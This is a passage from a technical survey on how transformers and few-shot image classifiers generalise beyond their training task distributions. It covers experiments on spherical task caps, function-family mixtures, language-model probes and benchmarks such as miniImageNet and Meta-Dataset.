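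Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, one for each cap size from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Every prompt used a new vector from the cap and contained 50 examples. Each transformer saw about 7.4 million tasks over 58,000 steps of 128 prompts, so a shortage of training tasks is unlikely to explain its failures. They tested the transformers on vectors from bands 5 degrees wide, at distances from the pole up to the opposite side of the sphere.

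Transformers trained on caps below about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and failed outside it. From about 120 degrees upwards, they did similarly well everywhere. That includes the band starting 175 degrees from the pole, which lies at least 55 degrees from any task in a 120-degree cap. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, the threshold moved to about 135 degrees. (With caps 15 degrees apart, both figures are approximate.)

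The geometry of ten dimensions makes a 120-degree cap larger than it sounds.

| Cap angle | Share of the sphere | Lowest loss before any example | Loss at 175° using the nearest task in the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | under 0.0001% | 0.055 | 3.88 |
| 45° | 0.7% | 0.42 | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 1.000 | 0.47 |

If Q were spread evenly over the whole sphere, only 6% of the test tasks would lie outside a 120-degree cap. A transformer that failed on all of them might still show only a modest shift gap. Testing separate bands reveals the failure, because a Q concentrated near the opposite pole contains only unfamiliar tasks.

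Coverage alone doesn't explain the threshold, though. Goddard and colleagues also found it near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75% of the sphere. The threshold didn't move when they used 2, 3 or 10 layers. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, argue that test vectors must lie in the span of the training vectors, which means they must be sums of multiples of training vectors. Even the 15-degree cap spans all ten dimensions, so this condition can't distinguish caps that work from caps that don't.

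The angle depends on the kind of task. It was about 135 degrees for a classification problem. For a nonlinear network with 12 parameters, it was about 60 degrees when all the parameters came from a single sphere and about 135 degrees when each layer's parameters came from a separate sphere. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs, instead of the weights, to a cap, they saw a noisier transition at about 105 degrees.

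### Why the ideal predictor stays inside the cap

A Bayesian predictor optimal for P could not produce the result at 120 degrees. Vectors outside the cap have zero probability under its prior, so its estimate is a weighted average of vectors inside the cap. After 50 noiseless examples of an outside task, nearly all the weight falls on the vectors that fit best, which lie roughly at the point of the cap nearest to the true vector.

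(Goddard and colleagues put the estimate in the cap itself. An average of points on a sphere can fall inside the sphere, but after 50 examples the difference is small.)

The last column of the table gives the squared distance to that nearest point, which is also the average squared error of the predictions. Ignoring the examples and always answering zero would give an error of 1. The ideal predictor for a 90-degree cap would do worse than that on a test task at 175 degrees. With caps of 45 degrees or more, the transformers beat the ideal predictor on these distant tasks, though they needed much larger caps to perform well over the whole sphere. They generalise further than the ideal predictor because they have not learned the optimal rule for P.

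Specialising helps when examples are scarce. Before any examples, predicting with the average vector of the 15-degree cap gives an expected loss of only 0.055. Ordinary least squares, using the smallest weights that fit, has an average loss of 1 − k/10 after k noiseless examples, so it doesn't beat this until the tenth. In the experiments, transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares on short contexts. On long contexts, the one trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares, even on tasks from that cap.

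This advantage almost disappears for wide caps. Knowing that a vector comes from a 120-degree cap lowers the loss before the model sees any examples only from 1 to 0.999. A rule for the whole sphere therefore does almost as well under P as one that uses the cap, which makes the broad generalisation less surprising. This can't be the full explanation either, because in three dimensions the same knowledge lowers the loss much further, to 0.94, and the threshold is still about 120 degrees.

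With narrow caps, specialisation happens in two stages. Early in training on a 45-degree cap, the transformer behaved as if it used only the part of each input that points towards the pole. Its training loss was then close to that of a transformer whose inputs had every other component set to zero. Later it began to use the other directions too. Transformers trained on caps of 45 degrees or more handled weight vectors shorter than any in training.

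### How many tasks, and how wide a range

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 cap widths and 10 numbers of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. They tested each model on tasks within 5 degrees of the pole and on tasks at 175 degrees. They rescaled the losses to make them comparable across caps and counted a loss below 0.01 as success.

| Regime | New tasks near the pole | Tasks near the opposite pole | Typical training set |
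|---|---|---|---|
| In-weights learning | Failure | Failure | Few tasks |
| In-distribution generalisation | Success | Failure | Many tasks, narrow cap |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Success | Success | Many tasks, wide cap |

In-weights learning means the model fits its training tasks without learning a method for new ones, as in the recall regime of Raventós and colleagues. This is a sampling failure, which more tasks from the same cap can fix. In the middle regime, the sampling gap is small and the shift gap is large. The boundary of successful generalisation runs diagonally across the diagram, so the number of tasks and the width of the cap can't be judged separately. With few tasks, a wide cap could worsen performance near the pole because the tasks would be spread too thinly.

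The test near the pole isn't quite a test on P, because its tasks can be drawn from P but are far more common under Q. In ten dimensions, nearly all of a narrow cap lies close to its rim, and the central 5 degrees of a 15-degree cap hold only about one in 20,000 of its tasks.

Some models generalised with 2,048 tasks or fewer, well below the roughly 16,384 in the earlier experiment. However, Goddard and colleagues measured the number of tasks at which the loss falls below a fixed level, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured the number at which more data on the same tasks stops pushing the transformer towards recall. The experiments also differed in noise and number of inputs.

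### Choosing among familiar kinds of function

The evidence looks much less favourable when the test functions differ in kind from the training functions. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined dense linear functions of 20 inputs, in which every input matters, with sparse ones, in which only two do. The resulting model predicted functions from each family about as well as a model trained on that family alone, so it could infer from the examples which family they came from. Models trained on only one of the families did badly on the other.

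Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. The model fitted either one. Its predictions for a weighted sum of the two were reasonable when the line or the wave dominated, but erratic and unsupported by the examples in the prompt when both contributed substantially.

Waves with unusual frequencies gave a similar result. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million fell below 0.01 or above 5. The model's predictions were adequate at moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. P could produce all of these waves, so a formal definition of "out of distribution" as zero probability would not include them, even though a billion training prompts would contain at most about a hundred from the extreme ranges.

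In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate transformers on linear functions, on quadratic functions (weighted sums of squared inputs) and on small neural networks, then tested each on all three. For comparison, they fitted a model of the training kind to each prompt's examples by gradient descent. Given enough examples, the transformer's error on an unfamiliar kind of function approached that of the fitted model. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions treated quadratic data as if a linear function had produced them.

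The pattern of errors supports this reading. Linear regression fits erratically, and its error spikes, when it has exactly as many examples as unknown weights, here 20. The transformers trained on linear or quadratic functions showed the same spike on unfamiliar functions. Linear regression is useless for quadratic data in any case, because these functions have no linear part.

Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three kinds and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and sums of linear and quadratic ones. It did about as well as the best of the three transformers trained on a single kind. They call this a preference for low test error, meaning that the model selects whichever familiar kind best fits the examples. The experiments support that description better than the accompanying theorem does. As written, one of the theorem's conditions requires the matrix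 xxᵀ of a single example to have no eigenvalue below 1. This is impossible when x has two or more entries, because the matrix then always has an eigenvalue of zero.

A prompt can also combine kinds of task that a model has only seen separately. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, but never on both in one prompt. At test, the examples switched from linear to quadratic partway through. Predictions on the quadratic part were worse when more linear examples came first, and additional quadratic examples reduced the error with diminishing returns. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, possibly because they had partly forgotten the linear functions, which would make them less adaptable in general.

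### Whether the experiments disagree

Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Raventós and colleagues, although they present it as a refutation. They trained transformers on up to a million different linear functions, far beyond the earlier threshold, and found no improvement on quadratic functions or small neural networks. Raventós and colleagues tested new linear functions, and the later experiment does not show that transformers fail on those. Wang and colleagues also accept that in-context learning can handle new instances of a familiar kind. However, Raventós and colleagues' phrase "fundamentally new tasks" is too strong for new draws from P.

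The sphere experiment is harder to classify, because tasks outside the cap have zero probability under P. A transformer can still succeed on them because the right answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the cap. Fifty noiseless examples completely determine a linear function of ten inputs, whether its weights come from inside or outside the cap. Least squares therefore has no error on long prompts under either distribution, and the transformer only has to learn least squares or something close to it. For this reason, Goddard and colleagues class their test as a special kind of covariate shift.

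Linear least squares gives the wrong answer on quadratic functions. A rule that fits a linear function when one matches the examples exactly, and a quadratic one otherwise, could work on both distributions. But this rule would have the same loss as least squares on the linear training tasks, so training on more of them would not favour it.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues tests both situations in a single set of tasks. The transformer had to apply a linear function and then report the result as one of many arbitrary labels, which it could look up in the earlier examples. Training with a wider range of labels helped it handle labels it had never seen, though only the model trained with the widest range did well. The function was always linear in training, and a wider range of labels made no difference when the researchers replaced it with a quadratic one.

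The remaining conflict is over whether transformers can fit sums of familiar functions. Kwon and colleagues found that transformers trained on multiples of three cosine curves could fit sums of them, but Yadlowsky and colleagues found that transformers failed on sums of a line and a wave. The three cosine frequencies in Kwon's study were fixed, so the model had to find only three multipliers. In Yadlowsky's study the wave's frequency could vary continuously, and the model had to find it along with the wave's height and the line's slope. Prompt length may matter too. The linear-plus-quadratic functions of Wang and colleagues have 40 unknown weights, and the formula for linear attention suggests that learning to combine two families of that size takes prompts of several hundred examples.

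The span condition is therefore a poor guide outside linear problems with long prompts, though it is still informative when it is not met. Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors, and the transformers did not generalise.

### Language models and the unknown P

Language models have no defined list of training tasks, and nobody knows how often each kind of task occurs in their training text. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) treat each training document as the product of a hidden task drawn from a prior distribution they call "inaccessible". Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure its diversity.

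R_Q remains easy to measure, since anyone can write test tasks and count the errors. R_P can't be measured directly because nobody can draw a fair sample of tasks from P, so researchers can only infer the shift gap from other evidence. A low R_Q is also hard to interpret, because the model may have memorised the test data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites work by Bordt and colleagues showing that some strong results on small tables of data can't be distinguished from memorisation of those tables.

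When P is unknown, it is also easy to argue in a circle. Wang and colleagues discuss a finding that language models can identify who wrote private messages that were not in their training text. They reply that the text may have contained other authorship problems, so the task could still be of a familiar kind. The objection is fair, but one can raise it against any success. If every success counts as in-distribution and every failure as out-of-distribution, the claim that models succeed only in distribution can't be wrong. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a genuinely new task from recovering one seen in training, and asks how the ability to learn a new task depends on its relation to the training distribution. To answer that for a language model, researchers need some reason, independent of the model's performance, to think that a task is far from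 P.

### Changing a familiar task

One solution is to keep the problem the same and change how it is presented. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues asked language models questions about graphs (networks of points and connections). They held the graph, the question and the model fixed and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the question.

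This evidence is unusually clean because, as long as every description lists the same points and connections, the lowest loss that any rule could reach is the same for all of them. Differences in accuracy then reflect differences in excess loss, not in the difficulty of the problem itself. A natural explanation is that the descriptions that gave lower accuracy were rarer in training, but the results don't prove this, because a description can also be hard for a transformer to process however often it has appeared.

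Wang and colleagues instead used familiar tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its French translation, but spelled every answer in the examples backwards. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, was more likely to reverse the word in the question than to find the right answer and reverse it. The researchers conclude that the model falls back on the more common of two unusual tasks. But the correct response also takes two operations instead of one, so the result doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

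In their other test, Wang and colleagues tried to construct a task that was very unlikely to appear in the training text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B. They applied a random linear rule to the first 30 numbers to sort words into ten classes, and gave each class an arbitrary label. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it could find an earlier occurrence of the same word and copy its label.

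To check that the classification task was learnable, they trained a small transformer on tasks of the same type, and it did well. But that transformer used only 20 numbers per word and had already learned the type of rule from training. Llama-3-8B would have had to identify from the prompt which 30 of 4,096 numbers mattered. It isn't clear that any method without this prior information could have done so from the available examples, so part of the high R_Q may be unavoidable. Llama-3-8B's age and size also make this weak evidence about current systems.

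### Unfamiliar instructions and combined tasks

A task may be familiar to a model even when the wording of the request is not. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, October 2026) give the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "revert" to mean "reply" to a model whose training data mostly uses the word for undoing changes to code. They call an instruction unsupported if the training data never paired it with the intended task. Given such an instruction, an ideal Bayesian predictor rules out the intended task, whatever examples follow.

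To get past this, Tong and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of the task varies smoothly between familiar and unfamiliar instructions. An unfamiliar instruction then counts as strong but finite evidence for the wrong task. Suppose it makes the wrong task 1,000 times more likely, and each example in the prompt doubles the odds of the right one. Ten examples cancel the instruction, and twenty leave the right task ahead by about 1,000 to 1. In this analysis, repeating the instruction beside every example has no effect, because the copies add no new evidence.

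When each example comes with a different strange instruction, adding examples can make the wrong task more likely. This happens if, for instance, each instruction triples the odds of the wrong task while its example only doubles the odds of the right one. For added examples to help, their evidence for the right task must grow faster than the instructions' evidence for the wrong one.

The guarantee applies to an idealised predictor. Training data provide no information about instructions that never occurred with the task, so the smooth extension is an assumption about the model. The formula for a real model has an extra error term, which more examples don't necessarily reduce.

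Tong and colleagues also consider tasks that never occurred in training but break down into steps that did. The model does not need training on the whole task if it can carry out one familiar step at a time, but errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 82% of the time. A single unfamiliar or unstable step can make the whole sequence fail. The analysis assumes the plan is already known, although finding one may be the hardest part of an unfamiliar problem.

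Jiao and colleagues offer a similar theoretical account of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show intermediate steps as well as answers. In their theory, such examples help because they split a complex problem into simpler tasks that the model mastered during training. If so, the reversed-answer test should become easier when the prompt shows the ordinary answer before its reversal. The model's poor result when answering directly doesn't show whether it could combine the two operations in steps.

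### Adding a second stage of training with known tasks

Researchers can regain some control by training an existing language model further on tasks they choose. They then know the second set of tasks, though the original P remains unknown. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (October 2026), with a method called CoDI. (They are a different team from the one behind the reversed-answer test.) One copy of a model sees a few solved examples, but not the new question, and writes a general rule and a procedure. Another copy, whose weights stay fixed, applies them to the question. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when its rules improve the second copy's answers.

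The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The team split the evaluation tasks into those in-distribution and those out-of-distribution for the additional training. In the table, "Examples only" means ordinary in-context learning without that training. MetaICL is an earlier method that trains a model across tasks without asking it to write rules.

| Model and method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
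|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, examples only | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MetaICL | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, CoDI | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5, examples only | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples only | 84.7% | 84.0% |

CoDI training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 35.3 points on the in-distribution tasks but by only 9.7 points on the out-of-distribution tasks, so most of the benefit did not transfer. After training, the model scored only 1.7 points lower on the out-of-distribution tasks. The final scores were this close because the out-of-distribution tasks were much easier for the model. It had scored 24 points higher on them before training, which offset nearly all of the difference in gains.

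MetaICL shows a larger loss, with a gain of 2.7 points in distribution and a drop of 24.7 out of distribution. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems also fell, from 63% to 17%. A drop this large suggests that the training damaged the model's general ability to work through problems, so specialisation to the training tasks is unlikely to be the whole reason for the loss.

Asking for an explicit rule doesn't help by itself. Without the additional training, GPT-5's out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 73.7% to 61.7% when it had to write a rule before seeing the question, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 84.0% to 78.7%. For Qwen3-4B, the trained weights improved accuracy only slightly, from 53.3% to 55.6%, when the model went back to ordinary examples.

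GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not receive the additional training, so the labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" do not apply to them. GPT-5 still scored 6.7 points lower on the out-of-distribution tasks, while Qwen3-4B, before the additional training, scored 24 points higher on them. The group of tasks that is harder for one model can therefore be easier for another. A comparison that corrects for difficulty has to use the same model before and after training, but there is no earlier score for a language model's original training.

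## Image benchmarks with unseen classes

Unlike developers of language models, researchers who test few-shot image classifiers know every class that appeared in the training tasks, so they can easily draw new tasks from P. But the standard benchmarks measure only R_Q, and researchers disagree about whether the test tasks in these benchmarks come from a new distribution.

### How researchers build the tasks

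miniImageNet contains 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 600 images of each. Of these classes, 64 are for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. To make a training task, a program picks five of the 64 training classes, labels them 1 to 5, and draws a few images of each as the support set and some others as the query set. If each class has one support image, researchers call this a 5-way 1-shot task. Test tasks are made in the same way from the 20 test classes, and a system's score is its average accuracy on their query images. Researchers use the validation classes to choose settings and to decide which version of the trained network to keep.

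The 64 training classes in miniImageNet can form 7.6 million different groups of five, so the supply of training tasks looks almost unlimited. CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark with smaller images, also splits its classes at random. FC-100 and tieredImageNet instead keep related classes together, so their test classes belong to broader categories that are also absent from training.

### What counts as a draw

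Setlur and colleagues argue that splitting the classes at random does not guarantee that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, because meta-learning samples tasks rather than classes. A random split makes two sets comparable only if it divides the sampled units, which here are groups of five classes.

Their proof first assumes that a single distribution produced both sets of tasks, as independent draws. That distribution would need a pool containing both the training and the test classes. If the pool were just miniImageNet's 100 classes, a random group of five would fall entirely within the 64 training classes only about 10% of the time, and the chance of 100 training tasks in a row doing so is below 10⁻⁹⁹. If the pool held a million classes, the training and test tasks might well have no class in common, but 1,000 training tasks would then include nearly 5,000 different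 classes instead of 64. The proof also allows some classes to be more common than others. If every class is at least half as likely as the average, and the training tasks and the test tasks each outnumber the classes by 2.4 to 1, the chance that the two sets of tasks share no class is at most 1%.

Setlur and colleagues define P as the distribution of meta-training tasks, built from random groups of training classes, and Q as the distribution of meta-test tasks, built from random groups of test classes. No task belongs to both, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1. By this reasoning, even the random split of handwritten characters that Finn and colleagues used changes the task distribution.

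The classes can be treated as draws from a larger distribution. If the designers picked 100 classes at random from a pool of thousands and then divided them at random, any single training or test task would be a random group of five classes from that pool. The tasks would be identically distributed but not independent, because millions of training tasks share the same 64 classes and so sample only 64 classes from the pool.

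Both descriptions are correct, but they classify the same drop in accuracy differently. The drop on new classes is a shift gap if P covers only tasks made from the 64 training classes, and a sampling gap, caused by having seen only 64 classes, if P covers tasks from the whole pool. Either way, more tasks from the same classes won't remove it, and theorems that assume independent training tasks don't apply. For a system chosen from 1,000 candidates, Jose and Simeone's bound would be 0.0007 with 7.6 million independent tasks. But 64 classes can be split into only 12 groups of five that share no classes, and with 12 tasks the bound is 0.54.

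The reply doesn't work for FC-100 or tieredImageNet, where classes are split by category and even a single test task has a different distribution from a single training task.

Papers still use conflicting labels for tasks with unseen classes. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the training and test tasks come from "an identical task distribution" and share no classes. With this many tasks, both assumptions can be true only if the tasks are not drawn independently. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) describes new classes from the same dataset as "in-domain", whereas Setlur and colleagues call them out-of-distribution.

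### Old classes and new ones

Setlur and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice by comparing four methods on benchmarks whose training and test tasks are independent draws from one distribution. In FEMNIST, a handwriting collection, each task is to recognise one person's characters from a single example of each, and the researchers divided about 3,500 writers at random. In Zappos, the shoe collection described earlier, each task is to pick out shoes with two particular attributes, such as a high heel and an open toe.

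Three of the four methods train a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, and differ in how they classify those features. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's support images and assign each query image to the class with the nearest average. The other two fit a classifier to the support set, one by ridge regression and one with a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest margin between classes. The fourth method is MAML without the second derivatives. It couldn't run on FEMNIST, where the number of classes varies from writer to writer.

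| Method | FEMNIST, new writers | Zappos, familiar attributes | Zappos, new attributes | miniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.7% | 86.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 94.7% | 85.6% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 94.2% | 85.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.1% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

First-order MAML came last on every benchmark where it was tested, but the other three methods rank in opposite orders on Zappos and miniImageNet. The FEMNIST scores are too close to rank with confidence. When Setlur and colleagues cut the Zappos training set from 1,000 tasks to 50, prototypical networks' lead over the SVM grew from 1.5 to 3.6 points.

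These benchmarks differ in many ways besides the change of distribution, so the reversal could have another cause. A change of distribution also doesn't always reverse the ranking. For the column headed "new attributes", the test tasks used 30 attributes that never occurred in training, and the ranking was the same as with familiar attributes.

The two Zappos columns also give a direct estimate of the shift gap, which is rare in this literature. With five support images per class, accuracy was about 12 points lower on the new attributes for all four methods, assuming both columns come from training on 1,000 tasks. With ten images per class, the drop was between 7.5 and 9 points. Part of the drop may be because the new attributes are harder to recognise in a photograph.

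Ordinary miniImageNet scores can't be used to calculate the gap between training classes and new ones, because the benchmark sets aside no fresh images of the classes used in training. A system that scores 77% on new classes might score 79% or 95% on old ones. To measure the difference, Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused ImageNet photographs for each training class. For CIFAR-FS, FC-100 and tieredImageNet, they held back about a fifth of the training images.

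In all four benchmarks, the four methods ranked in the same order on old classes as they had on Zappos, but the order often changed on new classes. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between shoes and ImageNet photographs, because the same trained network is tested on both sets of tasks and the images come from the same collection.

Some training choices also improved performance on new classes but worsened it on old ones. These included a lower learning rate for first-order MAML on FC-100, training prototypical networks on tasks with more than five classes, and always using the same support images for a given class. Two systems that began with ordinary classifier training beat all the meta-learning methods on new miniImageNet classes, but did not beat the best of them on old ones.

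A plausible explanation is that the network learns to recognise its 64 training classes specifically, much as small transformers recall their training tasks. It then needs the support set only to match labels to familiar classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary classifier training teaches those classes most directly but didn't give the best results on them.

Setlur and colleagues also built tasks that mixed old and new classes. Accuracy never rose as the share of new classes grew. On miniImageNet, the ranking of methods on old classes mostly held when at most about a fifth of the classes were new. So a designer who can't predict how unfamiliar the test tasks will be can't rely on the ranking from old classes or the one from new classes.

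### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers regularly save the network's weights during training and usually keep the saved version, or checkpoint, with the highest accuracy on the validation classes. But the validation classes differ from the test classes, so that checkpoint may not be the most accurate on the test classes.

On FC-100, this rule lowered test accuracy by 1.1 points for the SVM, 1.2 for ridge regression, 0.7 for prototypical networks and 0.9 for first-order MAML, compared with the best checkpoint in each run. The best scores of different methods often lie less than 1.5 points apart, so a poor choice of checkpoint can change which method appears best. These losses are measured against a checkpoint chosen with hindsight, which would look better than one chosen by any practical rule even without a distribution shift. However, Setlur and colleagues found that the rankings of checkpoints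 by validation and test accuracy were more similar on Zappos, where both sets of tasks come from one distribution.

In one miniImageNet run, test accuracy began to fall after the 30th epoch, while validation accuracy generally held steady or rose. From then on, the rankings of checkpoints by validation accuracy and by test accuracy were slightly negatively correlated.

New images of the training classes can also be used to select a checkpoint, but this does not always work better. The table shows how accurate the checkpoint selected by each rule was on new classes.

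| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Prototypical networks, tieredImageNet | SVM, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Best on old classes | 80.45% | 80.49% |
| Best on validation classes | 80.05% | 82.65% |
| Best on test classes (hindsight) | 80.45% | 82.79% |

Choosing settings is just as serious a problem when researchers adapt a large pretrained model. In practice, someone with one labelled image per class has no validation set from the same source. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, call reliance on such a set the "validation set illusion". They fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image model pretrained without labels, on ten one-shot tasks made from the same satellite images and classes. The best learning rate for the main network varied by a factor of 25 across these tasks.

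One solution is to fine-tune with several settings and combine the predictions. On satellite images, nine individual settings gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, with an average of 60.0%, and the combination reached 70.7%. On photographs of aircraft, the combination scored higher than any single setting. This method removes the need for validation data from the test source but requires several training runs per task.

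### How much twenty test classes can show

The miniImageNet scores in the table of methods have a margin of error of about 0.15 points, which accounts for the random choice of tasks from the 20 test classes but not for the choice of those classes. When Setlur and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 test classes from a pool of 120 unused ImageNet classes, the accuracy of one trained network varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard deviation was 3.1 points with a pool of 552 classes and a network trained on tieredImageNet classes.

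A comparison between two methods is more reliable than either score alone, because an unusually hard set of classes tends to lower both scores. One study measured this reliability using two trained networks, one prototypical and one using ridge regression, whose true accuracies over the whole pool of classes differed by a known amount. It compared them on 100 random sets of test classes and counted how often the worse network scored higher.

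| Benchmark | Training classes | Test classes | Classes in the pool | True difference | Comparisons pointing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 64 | 20 | 120 | 0.5 points | 15% |
| miniImageNet | 64 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 points | 20% |
| miniImageNet | 64 | 20 | 552 | 1 point | 10% |
| tieredImageNet | 64 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 points | 20% |
| tieredImageNet | 64 | 160 | 552 | 0.5 points | 0% |
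| tieredImageNet | 351 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 points | 9% |
| tieredImageNet | 351 | 160 | 552 | 0.5 points | 0% |

Another 25% of the comparisons in the first row showed the better network leading by more than twice its true margin. When two ordinary image classifiers differed in accuracy by half a point, only 3% of comparisons with 100 test images per class ranked the worse one higher.

Each comparison used 20,000 tasks, so running more would hardly have helped. Using more test classes did help, as the reply about pools of classes would suggest. A lead of half a point on a benchmark with 20 test classes is therefore weak evidence that a method handles new classes better in general.

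### Tests on other datasets

New classes from the same collection still share its style of photograph. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combined ten collections, including handwritten characters, sketches, aircraft, birds and fungi. It kept two of them, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, entirely out of training. It split the ImageNet classes by meaning, with carnivores for validation and devices for testing. Tasks could have up to 50 classes, with unequal numbers of support images per class.

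Each method was trained twice, once on ImageNet alone and once on the training classes of eight collections. Comparing the two runs on the same test tasks gives a difference in excess loss. The table shows results for a form of MAML that initialises its final layer from the class averages, and for a simple baseline that trains an ordinary classifier and fine-tunes it on each support set.

| Test collection | MAML variant: ImageNet only | MAML variant: eight collections | Fine-tuning: ImageNet only | Fine-tuning: eight collections |
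|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 63.4% | 82.7% | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Sketches | 51.5% | 66.8% | 42.6% | 47.1% |
| Aircraft | 56.0% | 75.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | 49.5% | 46.5% | 45.8% | 43.1% |
| Traffic signs (never in training) | 48.8% | 52.4% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| MSCOCO (never in training) | 43.7% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 35.2% |

The MAML variant's accuracy on characters, sketches and aircraft rose by 15 to 19 points when other classes from those collections were added to training. On the two collections that never appeared in training, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 2.0 on the other. More varied training therefore helped mainly when it included tasks similar to the test tasks, although two held-out collections are too few to support a general rule.

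Fine-tuning is far ahead on traffic signs but far behind on MSCOCO. Triantafillou and colleagues found that fine-tuning gains more from additional support images, while methods based on class averages do well with very few and then level off. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the number of support images as well as the kind of image.

They also isolated the effect of meta-training by comparing two networks that used the same meta-learning method's classification rule at test time. One had been trained as an ordinary classifier and the other had been meta-trained for that rule. Meta-training usually helped slightly when the networks were trained on ImageNet alone, but with eight collections the benefit often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes made results worse.

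Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how much training on other classes from the test collection helps. They used eight collections and three meta-learning methods, with images reduced to 40 by 40 pixels. Compared with no pretraining, meta-training on other classes from the same collection raised accuracy by 33.4 points on average, and meta-training on a different collection raised it by 23.8. The 9.7-point difference is the advantage a standard benchmark gives over a situation with no related data.

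The advantage was only 2 points on miniImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-FS, but it was larger on handwriting and other specialised images. Training on the same collection wasn't always best. On tasks with 20 handwritten characters and five examples of each, training on other characters from the same collection gave 61.7%, while training on the best of the seven other collections gave 72.6%. The handwriting collection has only 20 images per character, so the network may have learned more from a larger one despite the mismatch.

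Fine-tuning on the support set made up part of the difference. It raised accuracy by 7.7 points on average after training on a different collection, but by only 1.4 after training on the same one. When the collection was the same and each class had only one support image, fine-tuning slightly reduced accuracy.

### Large pretrained image models

Many researchers now start from a pretrained model, which undermines the older class splits. A network trained on all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes has already seen every test class in miniImageNet and in the ImageNet part of Meta-Dataset. Tests on other collections are still informative. Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025), in *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, tested frozen ImageNet-trained networks on an extended Meta-Dataset. Without meta-training, they trained only a small classifier on each support set, yet their results matched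 or exceeded those of leading methods that add trainable parts inside the network.

In 2020, Guo and colleagues published a harder test in which systems train on miniImageNet and then classify images of diseased crops, satellite images (EuroSAT), skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays (ChestX). *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) explains that the satellite images are still colour pictures of natural scenes but lack perspective, and that the X-rays are the least similar of the four to miniImageNet.

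Recent work on this test often involves no training on miniImageNet. For example, *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) fine-tunes three pretrained models directly on the target images, including CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene or Trust CLIP?*, compare this approach with methods that train on miniImageNet. The table gives accuracies for five classes with one support image each, where random guessing would give 20%.

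| Method | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-rays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method trained on miniImageNet | 85.3% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 24.2% | 56.0% |
| CLIP, simple fine-tuning | 85.3% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 21.7% | 55.9% |
| CLIP, Liu and colleagues' method | 87.8% | 85.3% | 42.5% | 22.7% | 59.6% |

On the X-rays, no method does much better than guessing, even with five images per class. *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP with five images per class reaches 96.2% on crops, 92.5% on satellite images and 51.1% on skin lesions, but only 24.1% on X-rays.

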